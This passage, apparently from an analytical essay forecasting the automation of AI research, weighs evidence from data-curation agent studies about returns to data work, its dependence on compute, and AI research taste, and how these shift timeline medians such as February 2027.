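| Improvements in data dry up (r = 0.84) | 14% longer | 40 months |
| Chips have a weight of 20% (a = 0.8) | 2% longer | 31 months |

Some of the data studies show returns falling quickly. In Yujie Luo and colleagues' runs, most of the improvement came from the first valid dataset, and self-play stalled once few of the model's new tasks passed the filter. But these experiments lasted hours or days and mostly used one small model. A better base model or teacher may make further improvements possible, so a plateau within one run is weak evidence about r over several generations of models.

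There is better evidence that data work depends on chips. Quality scores, similarity measures and the agents' own predictions were all unreliable substitutes for training a model on the data and testing it. This suggests that *a* is lower for data work than for ordinary programming, where a quick test often shows whether the code works. A scoring function that could reliably rank two drafts on the same subject would raise *a*, and might speed up research more than a much faster agent would.

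The data studies measure research taste more directly than any other parameter, because an agent with a fixed training recipe has little to decide except which data to try next. In the median run of the AI Futures Project's filtered model, AI has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The evidence for this is mixed. In ParetoRSI-Gym, a human reviewer's data raised one target model's scores more than twice as much as Claude Code's data did, but the gains were roughly equal on the other two models. In the study of GPT-5.5 working alone, the agent kept reweighting the same categories for 23 rounds without improving on its best result. A median researcher would probably not have persisted with that approach for so long.

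In Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, the filtered model gives a median of February 2027, while extending the trend in research taste gives July or September. They attribute the difference partly to the filtered model's higher level of taste and partly to its allowance for further automation. If newer agents still choose experiments no better than the agents in the data studies did, that would be a reason to move the filtered model's median later by some or all of those five to seven months, and perhaps by more if the newer agents' taste is also improving slowly.
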